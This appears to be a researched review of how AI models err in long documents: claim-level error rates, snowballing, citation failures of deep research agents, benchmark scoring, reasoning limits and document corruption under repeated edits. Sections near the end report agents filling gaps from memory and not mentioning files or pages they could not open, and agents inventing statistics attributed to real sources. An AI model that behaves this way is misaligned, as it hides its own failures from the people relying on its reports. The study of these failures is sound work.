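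A longer text has more errors than a short one even if the model is equally accurate throughout, because it makes more claims. Studies that label whole responses cannot easily show whether each claim is also more likely to be wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do. But this could happen even if the error rate per claim were the same at every length.

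The same problem affects *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), in which models summarised news articles and other models judged the summaries. With a 50-word limit, the share of unfaithful verdicts fell from 7.20% to 5.04%, but a shorter summary has fewer places to go wrong. The first figure also covers six models and the second only five, so part of the improvement may come from dropping one model.

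Zhao and colleagues measured the error rate per claim directly. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. For each subject, they varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words, and scored the results with BAFE.

| | Precision at 100 words | Precision at 500 words | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
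| Biographies | 94.5% | 90.5% | 5.5% to 9.5% |
| Other subjects | 98.1% | 96.9% | 1.9% to 3.1% |

The claims became less accurate as the text got longer, though not dramatically. For biographies, most of the drop came early, with precision already down to 92.2% at 200 words.

Some arithmetic shows what this means for an editor. If a biography makes 12 claims per 100 words, and errors are independent, the two effects combine as follows:

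| Biography | Claims | Errors, on average | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 12 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 500 words, if the error rate stayed at 5.5% | 60 | 3.3 | 3% |
| 500 words, at the measured rate of 9.5% | 60 | 5.7 | 0.3% |

The longer biography has about five more errors. Slightly more than half of the increase comes from the additional claims, and the rest from the higher error rate. If the first 100 words were as accurate as the short version, the extra 400 words would have an error rate of about 10.5%. For an editor who must check every claim, the number of claims probably adds more work than the higher error rate.

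### Why did the error rate rise?

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations on the biographies. The first is error propagation, in which a mistake leads to further mistakes. They marked each claim in a biography as 0 if it had support and 1 if it did not, and calculated how well each value predicted the one k places later:

r_k = Σ(x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) ÷ Σ(x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the value for claim t, and x̄ is the share of unsupported claims in that biography. The coefficient was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart.

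They also planted errors. If a biography opened with Harrison Ford's correct birth date, July 13, 1942, they changed it to July 14, 1943 and had the model continue from there.

| Factual precision | Original opening | Altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted errors did almost no damage to the rest of the text. This is good evidence about isolated slips, but little else in a biography depends on the birth date. Changing someone's profession might have had a larger effect.

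The second explanation is that accuracy falls as the model has to take more preceding text into account. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a section of varying length on a person's early or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. They scored only the career section, and its precision stayed between about 92.3% and 92.8% however long the first section was.

The third explanation, called facts exhaustion, is that the model uses its most certain facts first and has to fill the remaining space with less certain ones. If this is right, a 400-word text on one topic should contain more errors than a 400-word text split evenly between two topics, and it did. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each topic had its own text and 88.3% when they shared one. Across all the pairs of topics, sharing a text raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

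Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause. Their experiments favour it over the other two, but the evidence is indirect because they could not observe which facts GPT-4o had learned. One of their examples does not fit perfectly, because the model had not run out of facts about the event it misdated. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, it wrote that he became a chief justice in February 2010, but in the 200-word version it wrongly gave the year as 2009.

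The exhaustion explanation also fits the theory of rare facts. A short biography can be written from facts that appear in many sources, while a long one needs details that may have appeared only once in the training text. This suggests that asking for 2,000 words on an obscure subject is riskier than asking for the same length on a famous one, and that giving the model more facts should help. The experiments stopped at 500 words and used one model, so they do not show how quickly precision would fall in a full-length report.

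### Do early errors snowball?

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) had argued earlier, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, that early mistakes cause later ones. They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with another false claim. When given those false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models therefore had the information to avoid many of these errors, but made them in support of an answer they had already given.

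This is consistent with the birth-date experiment, because a justification has to agree with the answer it supports, whereas most facts in a biography don't depend on each other. A draft that argues for a conclusion is closer to a justification.

In a biography where 9.5% of the claims are wrong, even the coefficient of 0.1 makes a claim about twice as likely to be wrong after an error (about 19%) as after a correct claim (about 9%). But errors are rare enough that this adds few of them in total, since each one leads to about 0.11 more on average. The effect also fades after a claim or two, so the error rate would rise near the beginning and then level off. This could not explain a rate that keeps rising over hundreds of words.

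Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that snowballing matters more than this. The study covers open models from three families, with up to 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In the Qwen3 family, an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in one with 8 billion parameters. Unsupported claims also became more common towards the end of a response. The figures below are for prompts from an extended version of LongFact, with the last column calculated from the reported increases:

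| Model | Unsupported at the start | Increase by the end | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% |

In the table in Chakrabarti's paper, the largest model had the fewest unsupported claims at both the start and the end, which does not support the paper's opening claim that bigger models are less reliable. However, the proportional increase from start to end was greater for larger models. This is useful to an editor because a strong opening can give a false impression of the rest.

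The increase could come from facts exhaustion, if the models put their best-known facts first. An intervention provides better evidence for snowballing. As the smaller model wrote, Chakrabarti compared its word probabilities with those of a stronger model. Where the two diverged sharply, the intervention lowered the probability of words on which the models disagreed unusually strongly. Doing this only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, so at least some later errors depend on choices made after the first one. But the procedure needs a stronger model to identify the risky words, so it does not show that the smaller model could have avoided the errors alone.

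### The same question, alone and in a longer answer

A model that knows a fact should give it correctly in both a one-line answer and a long one. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested whether 16 open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters do this. The test used five factual questions on each of 600 Wikipedia subjects, half from among the most viewed pages and half from among the least viewed. Every model answered each subject's five questions separately and also in one long response to a combined request.

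Nearly all the models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately than in one long answer. For 73% to 78% of the facts, a model was right both times or wrong both times. In most of the other cases, it was right in the short answer and wrong in the long one. Since the question was the same, a lack of knowledge cannot explain these errors. In four of the smaller models, the two formats relied on more similar internal components for facts answered correctly in both than for facts answered correctly in only one.

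Within the long responses, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the growing load of handling several requests at once. Alternatively, the later questions may have been harder, since the language model that wrote them from the Wikipedia articles may have started with the basics. Comparing the short answers to the first and fifth questions would help separate these explanations.

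They also describe "momentum". Accuracy rose from 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three consecutive errors. A mixture of easy and hard subjects would produce much the same pattern, even if earlier answers had no effect on later ones. Suppose half the subjects are popular and half are obscure, and a model gets 60% of the facts right on the popular ones and 20% on the obscure ones. Four correct facts in a row almost certainly mean that the subject is popular, so the chance of getting the next one right is about 60%. Three errors in a row suggest that the subject is obscure, so the chance drops to about 24%. Both results are close to the reported figures.

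With either explanation, errors come in clusters, so an editor who finds several close together has reason to distrust the claims around them.

### When a longer request gives better results

One recent result points the other way. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, a study of hallucination detectors, needed long responses to LongFact prompts. They added an instruction to write about 180 words on three numbered aspects of the subject, or about 750 words on ten. The share of responses that a judge labelled as hallucinated fell sharply in two models trained to follow instructions:

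| Model | Original prompt | 180 words, 3 aspects | 750 words, 10 aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 83.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.8% | 14.8% | 3.6% |

A third model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, stayed above 90% throughout. Fujikawa and Sato suggest that the instruction may have changed which facts the other two included. That would be compatible with facts exhaustion, because ten aspects give a model more well-learned facts to draw on. It would also mean that the structure of the request helped, rather than the length.

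Such a large improvement is hard to believe, however. GPT-5 mini judged each response as a whole, without references or a search. If a 750-word response makes 90 claims and only 3.6% of responses contain an error, about one claim in 2,500 is wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' 500-word descriptions of similar subjects, GPT-4o got about one in 32 wrong. Llama-3.3-70B is very unlikely to be more than 70 times as accurate, so the judge probably missed or didn't count small errors in long, orderly answers. Scoring the same responses claim by claim would show how much of the improvement was real.

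## Do sources and citations solve the problem?

Sources reduce a model's errors. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-5-thinking made fewer wrong claims in biographies when it could browse the web, probably because it could take a rare fact from a page instead of guessing. Citations also help the editor by showing where to check each claim. Both benefits depend on the cited page existing, containing the claim and being right.

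### From question to cited report

The simplest way to supply sources is retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches the web or a document collection for passages related to the user's request and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes as usual, with no guarantee that a sentence matches the page cited after it.

A deep research agent repeatedly searches and reads what it finds, then writes a long report with citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how open-source systems divide this work among several language models with different roles. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a planner drafts an outline, searchers reduce web pages to snippets and summaries, researchers turn those into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The paper compares the process to a game of telephone, because content and citations can get corrupted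 as they pass from one model to the next.

If the council wanted a report on the Aldermere footbridge, errors could enter at every step:

| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Planning the searches | The agent looks up repair methods but forgets that the council also asked about cyclists. |
| Searching | The search returns an out-of-date inspection report, or the current one fails to open. |
| Extracting snippets | "Six of the eight cables show no corrosion" becomes "show no corrosion". |
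| Writing notes | A summary of several pages mixes up two bridges. |
| Writing the report | The model adds a detail from memory, or attaches the right claim to the wrong page. |

### Three ways a citation can fail

| Failure | Example | What the editor sees |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist. | A link to a council web page that nobody ever created | A dead link |
| The source exists but does not contain the claim. | The inspection report, cited for corrosion in three cables | A working link to the right document |
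| The source contains the claim but is wrong or unrepresentative. | A 2009 inspection report that found every cable sound | A working link and a matching sentence |

In a finished draft, a source that lacks the claim is harder to notice than a dead link or a poor source. An editor can find a dead link by clicking it, and can often recognize a poor source from the reference, for example by an old date or the name of an internet forum. But a citation of the current inspection report looks the same whether the report mentions two corroded cables or three, so the editor has to open the report and find the passage. If the claim isn't there at all, the editor may have to read the whole document to be sure.

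### Links to pages that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten commercial models and agents gave in answer to 100 research questions. They counted a link as invented if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. This would include any real page that failed to open and had never been archived, so the figures are estimates.

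Each system invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of its links, and between 5.4% and 18.5% of its links did not open. The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. This gap comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, and most of its dead links had once led to real pages.

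On a second set of questions, written by experts, the share of links that failed to open was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's share rose to 17.4% in health and medicine. But dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues let the same three models check their links while answering, the share that failed fell below 1% by the study's main measure.

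### Real pages that do not contain the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, put three questions to each citation: does the link work, is the page about the same topic, and does it support the claim? They ran 14 models on 130 research queries. Software checked the links, and a language model judged the other two questions. These are four of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
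|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

An editor who only glanced at each page GPT-5.4 cited would have found almost nothing wrong, yet more than half of the claims lacked support from those pages. The study's term for the last column is "factual accuracy", but a claim also failed if the cited page did not mention it, so some of the failed claims may be true.

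The scoring was probably somewhat harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the citation was not meant to cover. The judge that assessed topic was given only 5,000 characters of each page. If the judge that assessed support was given similar extracts, it would have missed any evidence further down the page.

Onweller and colleagues found that results got worse when they raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which fact came from which page as sources accumulate. The starting figures may rest on very few claims, since an agent with two calls can't cite much (GPT-5.4's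 exact figure, 78.6%, would match 11 out of 14). But GPT-5.4 also fell from 46% at 10 calls to 37% at 100, so the decline doesn't depend only on the first measurement.

### Where the errors enter

A finished report does not show whether the agent misread a page, chose the wrong one or never looked for the right one. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore examined every stage from plan to report. They reconstructed each agent's steps from its web interface, then split the user's request into conditions, the plans into actions, and the notes and report into claims. Their benchmark (a standard test), DeepHalluBench, has 100 tasks.

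| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% |

A fabricated claim has no support in anything the agent retrieved, while a misattributed claim is supported by a retrieved page other than the one cited. An editor can fix a misattributed claim by finding the right page, but has to research a fabricated one from scratch or delete it. Together, the two kinds made up 22% to 32% of claims. These rates don't represent everyday use, because Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the tasks for causing the most hallucinations in two other agents and wrote the other 25 to have no answer.

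Neglected conditions are errors of omission. In one of the study's examples, an agent looking for jobs ignores the user's requirement that they be full-time. Every citation in the resulting report could be correct, so checking them would not reveal the mistake, but comparing the report with the original request would.

Zhan and colleagues also looked for planned steps that relied on an earlier hallucination. These made up less than 2% of steps in every agent they could measure, so the problem is rare even on difficult tasks. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the path.

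Hirsch and colleagues traced mistakes to individual models within three open-source systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They compared each model's output with the input it had received, so that a model was not blamed for an error it inherited. The systems did well when they handled one page at a time and much worse when they combined several:

| Output | Share with mistakes |
|---|---|
| MS-Agent: summaries of single pages | 0.9% |
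| AI-Q: snippets from single pages | 3.8% |
| AI-Q: summaries of all the pages from one search | 62.0% |
| AI-Q: researchers' notes | 70.8% |

GPT-5 nano, a very small model, wrote MS-Agent's single-page summaries, so the task does not seem to need a powerful model. Many of the mistakes in the other outputs were missing or incomplete citations rather than false statements, although 79% of the mistakes in AI-Q's notes were hallucinations.

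In AI-Q, by contrast, Hirsch and colleagues attributed 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, the model that writes the report, even though it made fewer mistakes per sentence than the researcher models. About 31% of the errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. The method may exaggerate the orchestrator's share, because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first model it finds to have made a mistake. If a researcher model and the orchestrator both mishandled a claim, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

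TrajectoryKit, which ran on a smaller model, failed more seriously. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to real sources. Only 7.1% of its sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 58.7% for AI-Q.

Two small changes to AI-Q seemed to help. One was an instruction to the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and the other was to give it the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes. In a test on 50 questions, each change raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to about 70%. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so some of the improvement could be chance. The automatic judge adds uncertainty, since it agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

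### Accurate citations of poor sources

A claim can match its cited source and still mislead. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, point out that the usual citation tests compare a claim only with the page cited for it, so a report based on outdated pages can get a perfect score. They chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as TikTok's legal status in the United States, and generated reports using current information or only information available up to January 2025 or January 2024. An existing measure of comprehensiveness gave the current reports 50.02 and the January 2025 reports, which were almost a year out of date, 50.04. Evaluators and editors have to search for newer evidence to detect the difference.

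An agent can also give a distorted picture of good sources. Zhan and colleagues took the passages that agents had retrieved, grouped them by meaning, and compared groups of similar relevance. The agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, so they favoured points that many pages repeated over similarly relevant points that only a few pages made. If ten news sites copied a press release stating that a footbridge was safe, and only the engineer's report mentioned corrosion, an agent with this tendency might leave the corrosion out.

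Which websites a model cites also matters. Rao and colleagues found that 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit, a discussion forum, compared with less than 1% for the other models. Even if a Reddit post contains the claim, it is weak evidence that the claim is true.

### Why benchmarks give such different scores

The same kind of agent can look reliable on one benchmark and poor on another. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced 100 questions that several later studies reused. Its scoring method extracts each cited statement, removes duplicates, fetches the cited page and uses a language model to check whether the page supports the statement.

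| Agent (2025) | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

These figures imply that a typical Gemini report had about 25 unsupported citations and a typical Perplexity report about three. An editor would therefore have far more to fix in the Gemini report than the nine-point difference in accuracy suggests, although the Gemini report also contained much more supported material.

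On *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, deep research agents scored 42.5% to 64.6% for citation quality, with Perplexity's own system in first place. The citation criteria, which experts wrote for each task, reward references to primary documents. A report that cites a newspaper article about a company's accounts could therefore lose marks for not citing the accounts, even if the article contains every figure. The tasks were also difficult by design. They came from real requests that had left users dissatisfied, and Perplexity revised the criteria if its own system scored above 90%.

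Even benchmarks designed to answer the same question may count different claims. Suppose a report makes 100 claims that need a citation. Forty have their own citation, and the cited pages support 32 of them. Another 40 come earlier in a passage that ends with a citation, and that source supports 16 of them. The last 20 have no citation nearby.

| Claims counted | Similar to the method of | Score |
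|---|---|---|
| The 40 with their own citation | Du and colleagues | 32 ÷ 40 = 80% |
| Those and the 40 earlier in a cited passage | Onweller and colleagues | 48 ÷ 80 = 60% |
| All 100 | Hirsch and colleagues | 48 ÷ 100 = 48% |

All three scores are correct, but the first excludes claims without citations. An editor who wants to know how much work remains needs the last one. None of the three measures what the report leaves out. *DRBench Pro* (2026) addresses this by scoring how much of a tree of related facts a report covers.

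The choice of judge also affects scores greatly. Claude Opus 4.5's overall score on *DRACO* was 31.9% when GPT-5.2 graded the reports and 58.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to which agent is better, or to whether agents have improved.

The systems in these studies are also older than today's best ones. Newer agents may well cite more accurately, but the lower hallucination rates that OpenAI reports for its recent models do not measure whether cited pages contain the claims.

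### When a source is missing and the model writes on

Sometimes a file fails to open, a website blocks the agent or a search finds nothing. A careful human researcher would tell the client, but a model may fill the gap from memory or from a search snippet, and the finished draft gives no sign of this. For example, the paragraph about the cables can read as smoothly as the rest even if the inspection report's appendix on them never opened.

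Such obstacles are probably common. Websites blocked Rao and colleagues' link checker for 6.6% to 17.0% of links, depending on the model, and most of these sites belonged to academic publishers. A research agent might be able to open pages that the checker could not, but it might also have seen only a title and abstract.

DeepHalluBench includes unanswerable questions, for which the right response was to report that no answer existed. Gemini's agent never did so, Grok's did in 8% of cases, OpenAI's in 28% and Perplexity's in 32%. The Qwen and Salesforce agents did so in 72% and 80% of cases, but they answered none of the answerable questions correctly. Zhan and colleagues counted a question as correct if either of two attempts succeeded, so these figures can overstate how often a single attempt succeeds.

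Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. It is therefore worth telling a model to list every file and page it could not open, although an instruction that works for coding may be less effective for a research report.

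An editor can also compare the files given to the model with the sources the draft cites. If the draft never cites a file, the model may not have opened it. A citation doesn't prove that the model opened the file, so the editor still has to look up at least one specific detail from each important file.

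## Can a model keep its reasoning sound over a long document?

A report can cite every source correctly and still contradict itself or reach a conclusion that its evidence does not support. Suppose the council's briefing on the Aldermere footbridge runs to 20 pages. Page 3 reports corrosion in two of the eight cables, page 9 estimates repairs at £40,000 per cable, and page 14 compares the total with the council's budget. If the model writes "three cables" on page 9, the estimate rises from £80,000 to £120,000, and page 14 may recommend a loan that the council does not need, even though each page looks reasonable on its own.

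Figures and terms have to keep the same value and meaning throughout a document. If "the bridge" includes the approach ramps in one section and excludes them in another, the costs will not match. Conclusions have to follow from the reasons given for them, and later sections have to be consistent with earlier ones. If the bridge is closed to cyclists on page 5 of a briefing, a cycle race can't cross it on page 17. These requirements all concern relations between statements, and the number of possible relations grows much faster than the text. Twelve claims form 66 pairs, and 120 claims form 7,140.

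### The debate over reasoning limits

Researchers have long disagreed about whether language models can carry out long chains of steps in which each step depends on earlier results. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) made an influential case that this ability is limited, using tasks such as multiplying long numbers. They argued that the models of the time often matched parts of a problem to patterns from their training instead of applying a general method, so accuracy fell rapidly as the problems grew.

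*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, made a similar case about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It used puzzles that experimenters can make larger or smaller. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. Reasoning models also wrote less once a puzzle was too hard for them to solve.

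Much of the criticism was about the test itself. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of Apple's versions had no solution. Six or more pairs, for instance, cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, so every model was bound to fail those versions.

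*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by Claude Opus, adds that limits on answer length can look like limits on reasoning, and that the length of a solution is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023, but a short rule determines every move. Apple's researchers later revised their paper to answer the criticisms of both puzzles.

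### How small error rates add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer another explanation for the collapse. They argue that the models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but eventually made errors in carrying it out.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of getting t steps right in a row is pᵗ. To find how many steps it can complete with a success rate of s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

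pᵗ = s

t × ln p = ln s

t = ln s ÷ ln p

| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it cuts the error rate to a tenth and so makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

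The formula also shows how a tiny, constant error rate could produce something like the collapse Apple reported. A model that makes 99.9% of its moves correctly would solve Tower of Hanoi 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. A fall to nearly zero is therefore not in itself evidence that a model can't reason, though the models Apple tested may have failed for another reason.

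Sinha and colleagues then tested execution separately from planning and knowledge. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. Almost every model got the first step right. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without writing out their reasoning, was less than 50% likely to have made no mistakes. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

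Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. A step counted as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just one mistake carried forward. Very large models coped well with a long, error-free record but still did worse when it contained mistakes. This resembles the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found in models that justified wrong answers.

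Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

That is encouraging, but the Qwen3 models may have avoided the effect because they did not look back at their earlier answers. A model writing page 14 of a briefing has to look back at page 9. If page 9 is wrong, the model either contradicts it or makes a second error by following it.

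Models are also less likely to point out mistakes in their own reasoning than in text from elsewhere. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) presented models with an identically worded wrong claim, either as part of their own reasoning or as text from outside. They were more likely to reject it explicitly when it seemed to come from outside. When it seemed to be their own, they often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. This may do no harm in a calculation, where only the final answer counts, but a document would still have the wrong number on page 3 and the right one on page 9.

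### What a proof checker adds

The strongest evidence against a low limit on AI reasoning now comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed the result.

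If a model got each line of a 17-million-line proof right with a probability of 99.9999%, its chance of writing the whole proof without an error would be about one in 24 million. A checker improves the odds by rejecting wrong steps before anything else depends on them. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without a checker, the chance of a correct proof is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If a checker rejects every wrong step and the model tries again, the model needs about 1,111 attempts on average to complete all 1,000 steps. Real proofs are harder because a series of valid steps can lead to a dead end, but the checker still keeps errors from accumulating unnoticed.

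Lean can do this because a formal proof has fixed definitions and rules that determine whether each step is allowed. Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what its writers intended, so mathematicians still have to read the definitions and the theorem.

Most prose has no such rules. The claim "The corrosion is serious enough to justify closing the bridge to cyclists" depends on what counts as serious, how much risk the council will accept and whether the inspection was thorough. Two competent engineers could disagree about it without either making a logical mistake. The premises are also claims about the world, and a program that checked only whether the conclusion followed from them would accept a valid argument based on three corroded cables, whether or not three cables were corroded.

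Software can still check parts of a document, though a person has to judge the recommendation. A spreadsheet can recalculate £40,000 × 2, and a script can test whether a table's rows add up to its total or whether every mention of the opening date gives the same year. So the Riemann proof is good evidence that a model can contribute to very long chains of reasoning, but weak evidence that an unchecked 20-page briefing will be consistent.

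### What repeated editing does to a document

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research tested how well models preserve a document while they work on it. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, fiction, music notation and Python programming. Each of its 310 test cases contains a real document, usually 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and five to ten editing tasks.

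Checking thousands of edited documents by hand would be very expensive, so every task comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one case, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it receives those files and an instruction to merge them in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original accounts. Laban told VentureBeat that the models did not know whether they were making an edit or reversing one, and simply attempted each task.

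After each of these round trips, a program compares the result with the original. It breaks both versions into meaningful parts, using rules specific to the field. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it considerably. Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 edits, with no one correcting the document in between.

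| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The best three models lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. Early results did not always predict later ones. For example, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but finished nearly 16 points apart.

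Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98% after 20 edits, the level at which Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for unsupervised work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models tended to do worse on ordinary prose and better on repetitive, highly structured text. Developers can train models on code by running it and rewarding programs that work, which may explain part of the difference. But the effect of prose itself was fairly small, so a document's format alone is not enough to predict how well a model will edit it.

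Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. A strong model's mistakes are therefore harder to notice, because the document stays about the same length. Changing a number leaves no gap in the text, whereas an editor may notice that a paragraph about the cables is missing.

### Tools, document size and irrelevant files

Four OpenAI models damaged documents more when Laban and colleagues gave them tools for reading and writing files and running code, even though the tools let them change a few words without writing out the whole document again. Their scores after 20 edits were about 6 points lower on average with the tools, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The tools gave the models more text to process, and the models often still wrote out files themselves instead of editing them with code. Most of the tasks also required some understanding of the text,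 so a short program could not do them alone. The setup was basic, and a product built for a particular kind of document could do better.

Longer documents suffered more. The researchers tested GPT 5.4 on versions of the same documents at different lengths:

| Document length | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
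| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

A document of 10,000 tokens is roughly 7,500 words of English, about the length of a substantial report. But this test used only one model and five kinds of document, all lists of entries such as calendars and playlists. The parts of a report are more connected, which could help a model work out the right content or make errors more likely.

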